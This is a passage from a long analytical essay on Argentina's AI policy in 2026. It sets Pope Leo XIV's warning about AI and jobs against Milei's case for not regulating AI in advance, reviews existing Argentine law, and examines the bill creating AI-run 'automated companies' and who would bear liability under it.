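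He told them to look constantly to the "existential peripheries", an expression Francis often used for people at the margins of society. He said unions should take account of the deep changes in the world of work and build bridges to precarious and informal workers and to those the formal system excludes. This is an awkward request for Argentine unions, because their members, dues and collective agreements come mostly from registered employment, and a *cartonero*, for example, has no employer for a union to negotiate wages with.

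The request also applies to automation. If a bank replaces its call-centre staff with AI, the union can negotiate severance pay and perhaps retraining. If some of those people then deliver food or sell goods on the street, they leave the union just when they need help. Leo's standard would oblige the union to keep helping them in their new work. He thus defended organised labour, which Milei's supporters often treat as an obstacle, but accepted part of a common criticism, that unions protect insiders.

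### The passage on AI

NoticiasNet reports that Leo warned about technology after this appeal to the unions. According to El Pregonero, he said that "artificial intelligence and deregulated automation can put so many jobs at risk" and become, in NoticiasNet's fuller quotation, "a true threat to adequate integral human development". He then said, in the sentence Argentine newspapers quoted most, that technology must always be subject to ethics and that "the algorithm cannot replace human discernment" or the intrinsic value of the worker's presence and effort.

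In the first sentence, Leo warns that AI "can" endanger "so many" jobs, but he gives no number or date in the passage. He is also concerned about harm beyond unemployment. "Integral human development" is the Church's term for the development of every person and of the whole person, including family, community and spiritual life. A country could raise its output with AI and still fail by this measure.

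In Spanish, Leo spoke of "la automatización desregulada". The adjective is singular, whereas one describing both AI and automation would normally be plural, *desreguladas*. On a strict reading, he was warning about AI in general and about automation without adequate rules. "Deregulated" also differs from "unregulated" because it suggests that somebody has removed existing rules. Argentine listeners would have known the word from the name of Sturzenegger's ministry, though that doesn't prove Leo chose it for that reason.

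A government could regulate automation without a law on AI. If a supermarket chain wanted to replace its purchasing staff with an AI agent, labour law could require it to give notice, consult the union and offer retraining, without requiring licences or tests for the software. On that reading, the Milei government's labour reform is at least as relevant to Leo's sentence as its refusal to regulate AI in advance.

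His claim about the algorithm could be a prediction that AI will never match human judgement, or a moral rule that nobody should let an algorithm have the final word on a person, whatever the technology can do. The prediction is risky, since AI systems already do many tasks that recently seemed to require an expert. The preceding clause puts technology under ethics, which favours the moral reading. So does the word "discernment", which in Catholic usage involves weighing a decision in conscience as well as choosing correctly, and requires somebody to answer for the result.

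For example, software might rank a warehouse's employees by speed and recommend dismissing the slowest. A manager using discernment would find out that one of them was recovering from an injury and another spent hours training new staff. The software could account for both facts if its designers included them, and its recommendations might be less biased than the manager's. Given this objection, Leo's claim holds only if human responsibility is valuable in itself, as his encyclical argues at length.

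He went further by treating the worker's presence (*presencialidad*, the Spanish word for being somewhere in person rather than online) as valuable in itself. This makes sense for a nurse or a primary-school teacher, whose presence is part of what they offer. It is harder to apply to someone who checks invoices, and an employer will reasonably ask who pays for presence when a machine does the same job at a tenth of the cost.

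### What Leo asked governments to do

After the warning, Leo said that public authorities "must watch to ensure this does not happen". NoticiasNet's introduction paraphrased this as a request that states prevent a massive loss of jobs, which is more specific than the quoted sentence. Leo called governments' commitment to stable policies for full employment and social inclusion irreplaceable. Citing his encyclical, he added that access to work for everyone is a priority and a criterion for judging the human quality of a model of development. Lejtman's headline used the demand for access to work instead of the one about algorithms.

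Leo placed these policies within an ethical framework in which the economy, the market and the state "operate subsidiarily in the just redistribution of opportunities". Those opportunities could include schooling, training or access to credit as well as money. Because Leo gave the state a role in redistributing them alongside the market, Milei could accept the aim of full employment much more easily than the means.

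The government could also claim that it already pursues full employment, because removing rules encourages companies to invest and hire. Leo's request doesn't rule out this approach in principle, but by his criterion, higher growth would not excuse a policy that left many people without work.

Leo's remarks at UCA do not amount to a plan for regulating AI. Neither El Pregonero nor NoticiasNet quotes him asking there for an AI regulator, checks on models before release or shared ownership of data. His remark about the dominance of a few is the closest parallel, but he made it about work in general. *Magnifica Humanitas* has a section on responsibility, transparency and the governance of AI, and calls for independent oversight and a wider distribution of technological power. The encyclical is therefore the better source for citing the Pope in favour of an AI law, because the UCA speech supports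 an active employment policy.

### From the speech to the headlines

Several newspapers merged the Pope's references to AI and deregulated automation. The Peruvian business daily Gestión's *El papa advierte que la inteligencia artificial desregulada puede poner en riesgo* (2026) applied "deregulated" to AI instead of automation. The headline in India's Open Magazine did the same, but also changed the word to "unregulated", which has a different meaning. Both headlines fairly summarize Leo's views, since he does want rules for AI, but they don't match what he said in that sentence.

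*Pope Leo XIV Warns Against AI's Threat to Jobs and Human Dignity* (2026), in another Indian newspaper, The Sentinel, presents the speech as a strong caution to Milei and the country's political leaders. But the passages that El Pregonero and NoticiasNet quote do not name Milei, his government, the bill on automated companies or the labour reform. Leo spoke of "public authorities" and governments in general. Diario Junio was more careful, making the comparison itself rather than attributing it to Leo. It described the speech as based on principles of Catholic teaching that contrast with much of Milei's economic policy.

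Other outlets hardly treated it as a speech about AI. Moreno's headline in La Nación led with unemployment, social justice and the role of unions and social movements. *Papst an Gewerkschafter und Unternehmer*, a report by the Austrian Catholic agency Kathpress, used the headline "Together for justice". La Nación published a separate article on AI the next day, which kept to the Pope's words about the algorithm. A reader who saw only the stories about "unregulated AI" would have overestimated how much of the speech was about AI, and would probably have missed what Leo said about people whose jobs no AI law would protect.

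### Popular movements and the appeal against polarisation

Leo praised *cartoneros*, small farmers and artisans for organising themselves. They "do not wait passively for State assistance", he said, but build community solutions from below. Libertarians could agree with the point about State assistance, but Leo also held that people who help themselves still have a claim on the rest of society. He connected the groups' demands with the three Ts that Francis had often named as requirements of social justice: *tierra, techo y trabajo*, or land, housing and work.

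He used subsidiarity to explain the connection, again applying the principle to large corporations as well as the state. It would count against a ministry that took over a recycling cooperative, and also against a company that used AI to route the city's waste collection and left the *cartoneros* with nothing to collect.

Leo also addressed Argentina's political divisions. El Litoral quotes him as saying, "To build a united Argentina, we must overcome dialectical polarisation". By "dialectical" he seems to have meant that each camp defines itself by its opposition to the other. He had opened by telling an audience of unions and employers that work is not an instrument of conflict. Their interests do sometimes conflict, and an appeal for unity doesn't settle who should bear the cost when a machine replaces a worker. But it makes it harder for either Milei's supporters or his opponents to claim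 the speech as their own.

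## The government's case for not regulating AI in advance

Milei made his case mostly to foreign audiences. In a Financial Times column published on 4 June 2026, he and Sturzenegger promised to keep AI free from "the deadly hand of premature and poorly understood regulation" (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina*, 2026). On 23 September he repeated the argument at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The same day he spoke to investors in a Citibank auditorium (Idiart, *Milei defendió el plan económico ante ejecutivos e inversores en Nueva York*, 2026) at an event organised by the Fundación Federalismo y Libertad, a libertarian think tank from northern Argentina (Lejtman, *Javier Milei en Estados Unidos*, 2026).

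Milei said he would not regulate AI in a speech to the US Chamber of Commerce on 15 October 2026, at its headquarters in Washington. He was there to collect the Chamber's first Global Champion of Free Enterprise Award (Hackbarth, 2026, *Milei Wins U.S. Chamber's Free Enterprise Award*). In Lejtman's transcript, the sentence on ex post rules contains the phrase "como muchos", which makes no sense in Spanish. Milei almost certainly said "como mucho", meaning "at most". On that reading, he was treating rules after the fact as the most he could tolerate. He went on to say of AI, "we will leave it free".

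Milei's promise is stronger in the Financial Times column than it was at the UN. The column commits the government to keeping AI "unregulated". At the UN he offered to avoid preventive rules, according to Política Argentina's *Milei desafió las regulaciones sobre IA* (2026). A company that read only the column might expect no AI rules at all. The UN version leaves room for courts to award damages and is much easier to defend.

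### Unknown harms

Milei calls early regulation "premature and poorly understood" because legislators would have to guess which uses of AI will prove dangerous. The argument is familiar in the Austrian school of economics, which he follows. Friedrich Hayek, one of its leading figures, held that no central authority can collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people. On this view, developers and customers find out what works by trying it.

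However, some of the harms are already known. Criminals clone voices to defraud families, and a lender's model can reject applicants from a particular neighbourhood. Not knowing every way a system could fail is a good reason to avoid detailed bans, but a rule can still require the developer, who knows far more about the system than the ministry does, to test it and report what goes wrong.

In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell set out a general way of choosing between liability and prior rules. Liability works better when companies understand the risks better than officials do, and it is cheaper to run because the courts act only when something goes wrong. It works less well when harm is hard to prove, when the company cannot pay for it, or when the damage is spread so thinly that victims rarely sue. Milei's argument about knowledge covers only part of this test. Liability suits a chatbot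 that gives bad tax advice, since the customer knows who sold it and the loss is limited, but it is poorly suited to a system that helps someone attack the electricity grid.

Milei's example of premature law is blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* (2026) quotes his complaint that it fell victim to "precisely the wrong legal architecture". The example is awkward for him because in February 2025 he posted about a new cryptocurrency, $LIBRA, whose price rose sharply and collapsed within hours. Analysts put the buyers' losses at around US$250 million. Milei denied wrongdoing and said he had shared the project without promoting it. Buyers who wanted their money back had to go to court after they had lost it. A libertarian could answer that they knowingly chose to gamble, which isn't true of people turned down for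 a loan by an algorithm.

Milei usually responds to warnings about AI by questioning the motives of those who give them. In the Fundación speech, which Política Argentina's *Milei mezcló a Astroboy y Terminator con cultura oriental y occidental* (2026) quotes at length, he said that states promote fear of AI and then offer "peace and security in the form of regulation". He said they frighten people with Terminator to subject them to Big Brother. He contrasted Western killer robots with Astro Boy, the kindly robot of Japanese comics. At the UN he said more soberly that "prudence does not mean fear". Governments do exaggerate dangers to gain power, but the dangers they exaggerate can still be real.

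Milei gave a better answer in an open letter of 18 June to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had criticised the plan for companies run by AI. In Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), he argues that the Industrial Revolution took two centuries. Building capital takes time, workers have to find new niches and demand has to keep up with supply. If AI spreads at a similar pace, a country can correct its mistakes as they appear.

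This is hard to reconcile with what Milei told the UN three months later, that AI could multiply productivity "in orders of magnitude that we do not yet understand". If he is right, the adjustment is unlikely to be slow. He partly concedes the problem in the letter, calling today's speed of change "somewhat dizzying".

### Adam Smith and the steam engine

In the same letter, Milei writes that people feared James Watt would bring chaos to the world, but Adam Smith and his fellow professors at the University of Glasgow gave Watt the shelter he needed to work on the steam engine. Milei says Argentina would now shelter AI in the same way.

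The usual account of Watt's early career differs slightly from this, in a way that supports Milei's argument. In the 1750s Watt was an instrument maker who had not yet started on steam engines. The Glasgow metalworkers' guild wouldn't let him open a shop because he had not served a full apprenticeship, so the university gave him a workshop on its own grounds. The guild's licensing rule protected established craftsmen from newcomers, and Smith attacked rules of this kind in *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776.

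But Smith also accepted some prior rules. In the same book he defended limits on the notes that banks could issue, comparing them with the obligation to build party walls to stop fire from spreading between houses. He admitted that both rules violated natural liberty, but thought governments should restrain the freedom of a few people when it endangered everyone. By this reasoning, the case for prior rules on AI depends on the system. It is stronger for a model that can find weaknesses in a bank's network than for translation software, which is closer to the trades that guilds restricted.

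Steam boilers later exploded, especially on American riverboats, and killed many passengers. The US Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stricter one in 1852, which required boiler tests and licences for engineers. Milei could fairly point out that nobody in Watt's workshop could have written the 1852 law, because nobody yet knew how boilers failed. Yet the law applied to boilers before they failed, and steam power continued to spread. The column's word "premature" leaves room for similar AI rules later, although the "never" he used in Washington rules them out.

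### Established companies and the state

Early rules can also protect companies that are already big, because compliance is harder for small ones. Some evidence comes from the European Union. After its data protection law took effect in 2018, websites dropped many of their smaller suppliers of tracking technology, and Google's relative share grew.

In the letter to Harari, Milei also argues that AI seems to lower barriers to entry in many activities, so economic theory suggests that companies will become smaller and more numerous. This is plausible for companies that use AI, since a designer who no longer needs an accountant, a lawyer and a programmer can start a business alone. It is less plausible for the companies that make the most advanced models, because training one costs more than almost any newcomer can raise, and the designer will have to buy from one of these companies. Their market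 became concentrated before most countries had any AI law. Legislators can also limit prior checks to the largest developers, exempting newcomers.

Elisa Carrió, who leads the centrist Civic Coalition, made the political version of this objection in an open letter after the Financial Times column. She accused Milei of promoting the "complete private totalitarianism of one corporation: that of Peter Thiel". Thiel, an American investor who co-founded the data analytics company Palantir and opposes AI regulation, had met Milei in Buenos Aires in April. Richard M. Sanders, a former US diplomat who quotes the letter in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, thinks Milei is a more conventional libertarian than her accusation suggests.

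Milei's reply to Harari also serves as a reply to Carrió. He argues that companies have to compete, which he calls "a supremely humbling experience", while authoritarianism comes from the monopoly of power that only governments have. He is therefore more worried about states than corporations.

Milei's distrust of the state is reasonable, and it supports limiting the government's AI systems before officials switch them on. In July 2024 his security ministry created a unit to use AI to predict crimes, patrol social media and analyse camera footage. In May 2026 he announced a "social digital twin", an AI project for social programmes, according to a headline in Política Argentina's *Milei apuesta a la IA sin controles previos* (2026). The EU's AI Act sets limits that apply in advance, including a ban on social scoring and restrictions on live facial recognition by the police. A promise not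 to regulate AI in advance, taken literally, would rule out such limits.

Not all defenders of free markets agree with Milei. Faro UDD (2026), a centre at a Chilean university, says in an editorial that neither the Pope's position nor Milei's fully reflects the classical liberal tradition. The editorial describes the libertarian as someone who invents institutions and will do anything to attract capital.

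### Productivity and new work

Milei gave his fullest account of the benefits on 12 November, at a gala held by Endeavor, an organisation that supports entrepreneurs. "Technology multiplies what a man produces in an hour of work," he said, according to Perfil's *Sin menciones al papa o al duro dato inflacionario, Milei habló* (2026). Higher output per hour means higher wages and cheaper goods. He rejected the claim that technological progress destroys work and cited Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who popularised the term "creative destruction" in 1942.

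Schumpeter used the term "creative destruction" for the way new products and methods keep ruining old ones. Railways ruined stagecoach companies, and the economy as a whole grew richer. History supports Milei on total employment in the long run, since most of the jobs that existed in 1800 have gone and far more people now work. But Schumpeter's theory is about whole economies. The destruction it describes is real, and a coachman who lost his job might not find one on the railway. Milei allows for this in his letter to Harari, where he accepts that there will be "adjustments along the way".

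The precedent may also be weaker this time because of a difference Milei himself describes. He writes in his column that the Industrial Revolution freed people from the limits of human muscle and that AI will free them from the limits of the brain. Workers whom machines replaced in the fields and workshops could move to jobs that depended on thinking. If machines can also do much of the thinking, it is less obvious where people will go. Milei could answer that nobody in 1800 could have named the jobs of 1900 either. That is true, but it is little guide to how many new jobs there will be or who will get them.

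Even if Milei is right about jobs, he still needs to show that prior checks would prevent the gains, and one of his own examples suggests otherwise. At the gala he cited a Swedish study in which AI improved breast cancer detection by 29%. The study was a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, and the software already had the approval that the EU requires for medical devices, so a useful product reached patients under ex ante regulation. Prior checks may well have delayed it, and delays can also harm patients, but the 29% figure itself came from careful testing.

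### The offer to investors

Finally, the government argues that a country without prior controls will attract capital. At the UN, Milei offered tax benefits and limited liability to make Argentina the most competitive place in the world to develop AI (CNN Chile, *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales para empresas*, 2026). In October, Sturzenegger told the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence that the country had a chance to get ahead of the world (Menghini, *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”*, 2026). A New York Times article republished by La Nación described Milei as promoting Argentina as a refuge without rules while other leaders were struggling to control the technology (Politi, *Javier Milei promociona a Argentina como un refugio sin reglas*, 2026).

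Most countries have no general AI law, however, so an investor who wants to avoid one has many alternatives to Argentina. Moving there also wouldn't exempt a company from the EU's AI Act, which applies to companies that sell their systems in Europe, wherever they are based. An Argentine company with customers in Madrid would still have to comply, and only products for the home market or other unregulated countries would avoid regulation.

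Investors also want to know how long a promise will last. Idiart (2026), in *Milei, ante empresarios e inversores en EE.UU*, reports that people who attended the Chamber speech were worried about the 2027 presidential election and the lack of economic growth. A successor could start regulating AI with an ordinary law. Investors' commitment may also be temporary. An opinion piece in the Buenos Aires Times, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Milei's ethics* (2026), argues that technology billionaires will include Argentina in their plans only for as long as it is useful to them.

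Milei told the Endeavor audience that the only thing the country had lacked was "clear rules", by which he meant stable taxes, property rights and access to foreign currency. The point also applies to AI. A company that doesn't know how an Argentine court will treat damage caused by its AI agent might benefit more from a short statute that settles the question than from a promise not to legislate.

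### Announced projects and money spent

The government's main tool for attracting large projects is the Incentive Regime for Large Investments (RIGI, by its Spanish initials), which Congress approved in 2024. It is open to projects of at least US$200 million in sectors that include energy, mining, infrastructure and technology. A company that qualifies pays lower income tax, can import equipment without duties and has freer access to foreign currency. The state guarantees it stable conditions for 30 years. A big enough data centre can therefore apply without any new law. Perfil's *Milei cuestionó los controles a la IA* (2026) reported that the AI debate had also become linked to a "Súper RIGI", an enlarged version of the scheme.

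At the Endeavor gala, Milei said companies had applied to bring in more than US$210 billion under RIGI and that the government had approved US$76 billion, a little over a third. Approval gives a company its benefits and a timetable, and the spending follows over years, so neither figure is the amount spent so far. Oil, gas and mining account for most of the large projects, so the totals don't measure interest in AI.

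The best-known AI project is Stargate Argentina. In October 2025 OpenAI and an Argentine company, Sur Energy, announced a non-binding letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia that would have a capacity of up to 500 megawatts and could cost US$25 billion. OpenAI was expected mainly to buy the computing power, which left Sur Energy and its partners to find much of the money. In July 2026 the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune still described the investment as planned. It also listed a plan by the software company Salesforce to invest US$500 million in AI in Argentina over five years.

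Sanders warns in that article of a "huge difference between announcements and actual investment". He counts 29 data centres in Argentina and 5,427 in the United States. The wider Stargate programme has also had trouble, including a pause in construction in the United Kingdom because of electricity costs.

Electricity is probably a bigger obstacle in Argentina than regulation. A 500-megawatt data centre running all year would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours, roughly 3% of the country's current consumption, and Sanders says the grid barely meets existing needs. Milei points out that Argentina went from an energy trade deficit of US$10 billion in 2023 to a surplus of more than US$10 billion, which he expects to reach US$30 billion. That surplus helps pay for imports, but it doesn't add power lines in Patagonia.

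The power could come from wind, gas or small nuclear reactors. Patagonia has strong winds and a cold climate that reduces the need for cooling, though water may be short in the dry south. The Vaca Muerta shale field has gas, but Sanders thinks its investors are more interested in exporting it. The government also favours small nuclear reactors, and CSIS's *The United States, Argentina, and Seizing the Moment for American AI* discusses plans to use them for AI infrastructure. Argentina has long experience with nuclear power, but small reactors are an unproven way to run data centres. Demián Reidel, the Milei adviser who led the state nuclear company and introduced the president to American technology executives, resigned during a corruption scandal.

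Perfil similarly says in its report on the gala that energy, minerals and talent don't guarantee investment, because data centres also need infrastructure, finance and predictability. Deregulation can help with some of these needs, for example by making it easier to import turbines or build a private power line, but the absence of an AI safety law does little to meet any of them.

### The law that already applies to AI

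Política Argentina calls the government's position "absolute deregulation". This accurately describes Milei's rhetoric, but AI companies in Argentina still have to obey many laws.

The constitution gives people a right to see and correct the data that others hold about them. The data protection law of 2000 generally requires consent before anyone collects or uses personal data. It also voids court rulings and administrative acts that judge a person's conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile. In 2019 the national data protection agency added that people seriously harmed by a fully automated decision, such as a bank's software rejecting their loan application, can ask for an explanation of its logic.

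Enforcement is much weaker than these provisions suggest. The 2000 law set the maximum fine for an infringement at 100,000 pesos. A peso was then worth a dollar, but after years of inflation that sum is now worth less than US$100.

Consumer law is stricter, making everyone in the chain from manufacturer to seller liable when a defective or dangerous product injures a customer, even if the customer can't prove carelessness. The Civil and Commercial Code, in force since 2015, applies a similar rule to risky activities. Lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a "thing" under the code and which uses of AI count as risky, so the first large cases will matter a lot. Judges may also shift the burden of proof to the party better able to supply the evidence, which would help someone injured by a system that only its developer can inspect.

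The code also lets a person with a legitimate interest ask a judge to stop unlawful conduct before it causes harm, if harm is likely. Unlike a licensing requirement, this remedy depends on somebody noticing the danger and going to court. Argentine law therefore already allows courts to act before harm occurs, despite Milei's objections to ex ante rules.

In some industries, companies need approval in advance whether or not they use AI. A company must register a medical device with the national medicines regulator before selling it, and software can count as a device. The provinces own their natural resources, so a data centre in Patagonia needs the province's approval for its water use and environmental impact.

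Argentina's AI rules are mostly guidance. In June 2023, under the previous government, the federal administration published recommendations for trustworthy AI in public bodies, covering human responsibility and the stages of a project. In 2024, after Milei took office, the data protection agency issued a guide for public and private organisations. Neither requires testing a model before release. Some provincial courts have set rules for their own judges. In October 2025 an appeals court in the province of Chubut annulled a criminal conviction because the ruling still contained a chatbot's note that the text was ready to copy and paste. The court could do this without an AI statute because judges are already required to do their own reasoning.

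Members of Congress from several parties have introduced rival AI bills since 2023. Many follow the EU in sorting systems by risk, banning a few uses and requiring impact assessments or human supervision for dangerous systems. None has become a general AI law. Bills that neither chamber approves lapse after about two years, so their sponsors have to keep reintroducing them. Milei's promise therefore mostly preserves the existing position, and he can keep it without winning a vote.

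Critics cited by the Buenos Aires Times say that Argentina lacks a comprehensive framework for data protection, transparency and liability. Argentina does have laws on data and liability, but a developer doesn't have to assess a powerful model before releasing it, report serious incidents or let an outside examiner see the model. A policy of regulating nothing in advance would leave these gaps open, and Leo's encyclical asks governments to fill similar ones.

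### The United States

Milei presents his AI policy as part of an alliance with Washington. In a March 2026 speech reported by DW, he called President Donald Trump a "key ally" and offered Argentina's critical minerals to the West. At the UN he said that AI was not geopolitically neutral and that the West should lead its development so that it reflects libertarian values, among which he included respect for life, liberty, private property and human dignity (La Prensa, *Milei, sobre la IA*, 2026). This is slightly at odds with the rest of his argument. If it matters which values AI reflects, somebody has to ensure it does reflect them, and he doesn't explain how a market would do so on its own.

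Lejtman describes the United States as the leading opponent of preventive regulation, which fits Trump's early policy. CSIS praises his executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI and calls Argentina's realignment a strategic opportunity. But American practice changed in 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that set up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to its text, the order does not create a licensing requirement.

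The administration nevertheless acted as if it could withhold permission to release AI models. On 12 June, eight days after Milei's column appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

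Milei could argue that Washington's checks cover a handful of models with possible military uses, and that Argentina, which makes no such models, has no reason to copy those checks. He could add that the episode proves his point about officials with too much discretion. But the Commerce Department stepped in even though the United States had no federal licensing law, and the lack of written rules left the companies with less warning of what the state would do.

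The American checks also limit what Argentina can offer. The leading American models reach Argentine users only after the US government has had a chance to examine them, and a data centre in Patagonia would depend on American chips that are subject to export controls. Milei can promise a foreign company only that his own government will not delay its product.

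## The bill to allow companies run by AI

On 29 May 2026 the government sent the Senate a bill to replace Argentina's company law, Law 19.550 of 1972. Three days later, Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) presented it to lawyers as a reform ranging from repealing the old law to admitting artificial intelligence. Most of the bill's more than 270 articles deal with ordinary companies and matters such as accounts, mergers and shareholders' meetings. Founders could do their paperwork online, and their charter would override much of the statute.

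Two new kinds of company have drawn most of the attention. One is the automated company, whose operations AI may run. The other is the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members hold digital tokens and whose rules run as code on a blockchain. A DAO would still need human administrators and a way to identify its members. *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) traces the bill to an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, the Argentine chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic.

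### How an automated company would work

Article 14 of the government's bill, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), defines an automated company as one that carries out its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other staff for its ordinary operations. Any type of company can qualify, from a firm with one owner to a large corporation. The founders must declare the automation in the charter and include the word "Automatizada" in the company's name, so suppliers can see that they are dealing with an automated company.

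To form the company, one or more persons sign a charter and file it with the public registry within 30 days. Founders who use a registry's model charter get its fastest procedure. The AI doesn't need a licence or prior testing. Article 2 forbids the registries from adding their own restrictions. Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) summarised the reform as reducing state intervention in how companies organise themselves.

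The AI cannot own the company, because Article 1 reserves ownership for persons, and Argentine law recognises as persons only human beings and the organisations to which it grants legal personality. The charter must give each owner's name and tax number. However, one company may own another, so several layers of companies can separate an automated company from the people who profit from it. Anyone who lends their name to a hidden owner has unlimited liability.

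The bill also requires a human in charge. Under article 88, the administrators, who do the work of directors, may be people or companies. If the administrator is a company, article 92 requires it to appoint one human to do the job, and the company shares liability for what that person does. Perfil's phrase "companies without humans" therefore fits the daily work but not the management.

Article 102 lets the administrators use AI to carry out operations and make decisions. It doesn't reserve any management decision for people, so an AI agent could set prices, choose suppliers and refuse credit to a customer. The owners still make the main decisions about the company itself, such as approving the accounts, distributing profits, appointing administrators and agreeing to a merger.

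The same article requires administrators to configure and supervise the system, and using AI does not reduce their liability. This is a safeguard, but a weak one, because the general rules on administrators do not limit how many companies one person may run. Someone who administered a thousand automated companies could give each about two hours a year and still formally be its supervisor. A court might well find that person negligent, but only after something had gone wrong.

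### Who would become a legal person

Press reports differ on whether the AI itself would gain legal personality. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), a dispatch from the Spanish news agency EFE, stated that the bill grants it to artificial intelligence. Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026) described a plan to grant it to companies managed by AI.

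Gestión is right. Article 3 gives legal personality to the company, as current law does, and article 14 treats the AI as a system belonging to the company. If the owners replaced one AI agent with a competitor's product, the name, bank account and debts would stay with the company, and the old agent would have no standing to challenge the decision in court.

The confusion is understandable, because the title of Milei's own letter of 18 June, "Legal personhood for AI companies", can be read either way. An automated company could also look much like an AI with legal rights to outsiders, since the AI might negotiate every contract the company signs.

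In 2015 the American law professor Shawn Bayern described a more serious route to the same result. He argued that under US company law a person could form a company, bind it to follow the decisions of software and then withdraw as its last member. The software would have no legal personality of its own but could use the company's. The Argentine bill makes this harder because a human administrator has to stay. An owner who promised to do whatever the AI recommended would come close to the same result, but could later change their mind.

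El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that current law requires a company to have people, either as owners or as representatives of the companies that own it. The bill keeps that requirement but removes the assumption that people must do the company's work, though no Argentine statute had required them to.

Leo's objection to legal personality for AI, as he worded it in October, therefore doesn't apply to the bill, under which AI would legally remain a tool. The concern behind his objection does partly apply. He feared that injured people would face an entity with nobody answerable behind it. An automated company would have a registered human administrator, so victims would know whom to blame, but it is much less certain that they would receive any money.

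### Capital, insurance and tax

Without limited liability, few people would buy shares in a business they don't control. Creditors bear the cost of this protection. A bank can protect itself by charging more interest or asking the owner for a guarantee, but a stranger injured by the business has no chance to negotiate.

Article 18 of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's bill limits the owners' liability to the contributions they have promised, even when the company owes wages or taxes. Under Article 30, they can freely choose the amount of capital. This figure mainly serves to measure the owners' rights against each other, so outsiders could not treat a large amount as a guarantee, and setting a small one would not be an offence.

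This changes less than critics might suppose. Since 2017 founders have been able to set up a simplified stock company with capital of two monthly minimum wages, a few hundred dollars. A traditional corporation has required at least 30 million pesos since 2024, but founders can avoid that by choosing the simplified form, so Argentina already has many companies that could not pay for the damage from a serious accident.

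Neither of the two articles on AI requires insurance. Existing insurance requirements would still apply, so an automated taxi firm would have to insure its cars like any other taxi firm. But a company whose AI gave financial advice or controlled farm machinery might have no insurance.

Tax is the least developed part of the plan. In their Financial Times column, Milei and Sturzenegger called for a competitive tax regime for the sector, and the headline of Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall’AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026) mentions tax breaks alongside limited liability. Article 14 contains no special rate or exemption. Without one, an automated company would pay the ordinary tax on company profits, which a 2021 law set on a scale from 25% to 35%. It would pay no social security contributions because it would have no employees.

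The tax benefits will probably come in a separate bill, because Argentina's constitution requires tax legislation to begin in the Chamber of Deputies and this bill began in the Senate. This bill could still make the benefits easier to grant. Once the law defined automated companies, a later statute could give them a lower tax rate in a single sentence.

### A US$100,000 accident

Suppose Julia puts US$10,000 into a new company, Surco Automatizada, which weeds vineyards in Mendoza. An AI agent finds the customers, sets the prices and steers a robot that sprays herbicide. Julia is the only owner, and her cousin Martín is the administrator. The robot passes through a gap in a fence and sprays the wrong vineyard, killing vines worth US$100,000. The company has no insurance, and its robot and bank balance together are worth US$10,000.

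Julia could run this business today through a simplified company that uses an AI agent as its software. The neighbour would sue the company. A robot carrying herbicide would very probably count as a risky thing under the Civil and Commercial Code, so the neighbour would have to prove her loss and that the robot caused it, but not that anyone had been careless. The neighbour would win, collect US$10,000 and bear the other US$90,000 of the loss herself, while Julia would lose only her investment.

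The figures are the same under the bill. Article 14 confirms that the company is liable with its own assets for damage its AI causes, and article 18 protects Julia's personal assets. The neighbour might find even less in the company at first, because founders who contribute cash need to pay only a quarter of it at the start, unless the charter sets a different share. If Julia had paid in US$2,500, a liquidator would have to demand the remaining US$7,500 from her, and the neighbour would still be US$90,000 short.

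She could then sue Martín. Article 112 preserves claims by outsiders against administrators who directly damage their property, but article 101 makes such a claim difficult because administrators are never strictly liable. The neighbour would have to prove that Martín intentionally or carelessly failed in a duty, and that this failure caused the loss. She might show that he never programmed the vineyard's boundaries, or that he ignored warnings after the robot strayed the previous week.

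Martín would have some good defences. Article 101 requires courts to judge each administrator on individual conduct and protects business decisions made in good faith, with enough information and a proper procedure. If he had bought a reputable system and followed its manual, he would probably not have to pay. Courts already generally require fault before making directors pay, so the bill mainly makes the rule more explicit and easier to defend.

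The outcome would depend largely on the robot's records. The neighbour could ask the judge to make the company produce them or to shift the burden of proof. But neither article 14 nor article 102 requires an automated company to record what its AI decided and why. If the company stored only the last 24 hours of data, the neighbour might be unable to prove that there had been earlier warnings.

Julia's own money is harder to reach. Article 3 lets a court hold a company's owner personally liable when someone has used the company to break the law, act in bad faith or frustrate the rights of others. The victim does not have to prove an intention to defraud, which is better for victims than one might expect from this government. However, courts must apply the exception narrowly, and the article does not list too little capital as a ground. The neighbour's chances would be much better if Julia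 had emptied the company's account after the accident than if the account had always been small.

Someone else might be able to pay. The Code also makes people liable when they benefit from a risky activity, which could include the winegrower who hired the robot, and a manufacturer may be liable for a defective part. However, the Code's rule on risky activities gives way to special legislation, and a defence lawyer could argue that the bill's article 14 is such legislation and places all the liability on the automated company. The argument is weak because article 14 does not make the company's liability exclusive, and Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

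The example also shows how limited liability affects safety. Suppose the robot had a 10% chance of causing this accident, and a US$3,000 sensor would have prevented it. The expected loss was US$10,000, so the sensor was worth buying. But the company could never lose more than its US$10,000, so its expected loss was only US$1,000. Julia would save money by leaving the sensor out, unless she valued the company's reputation or future profits at much more than she had invested.

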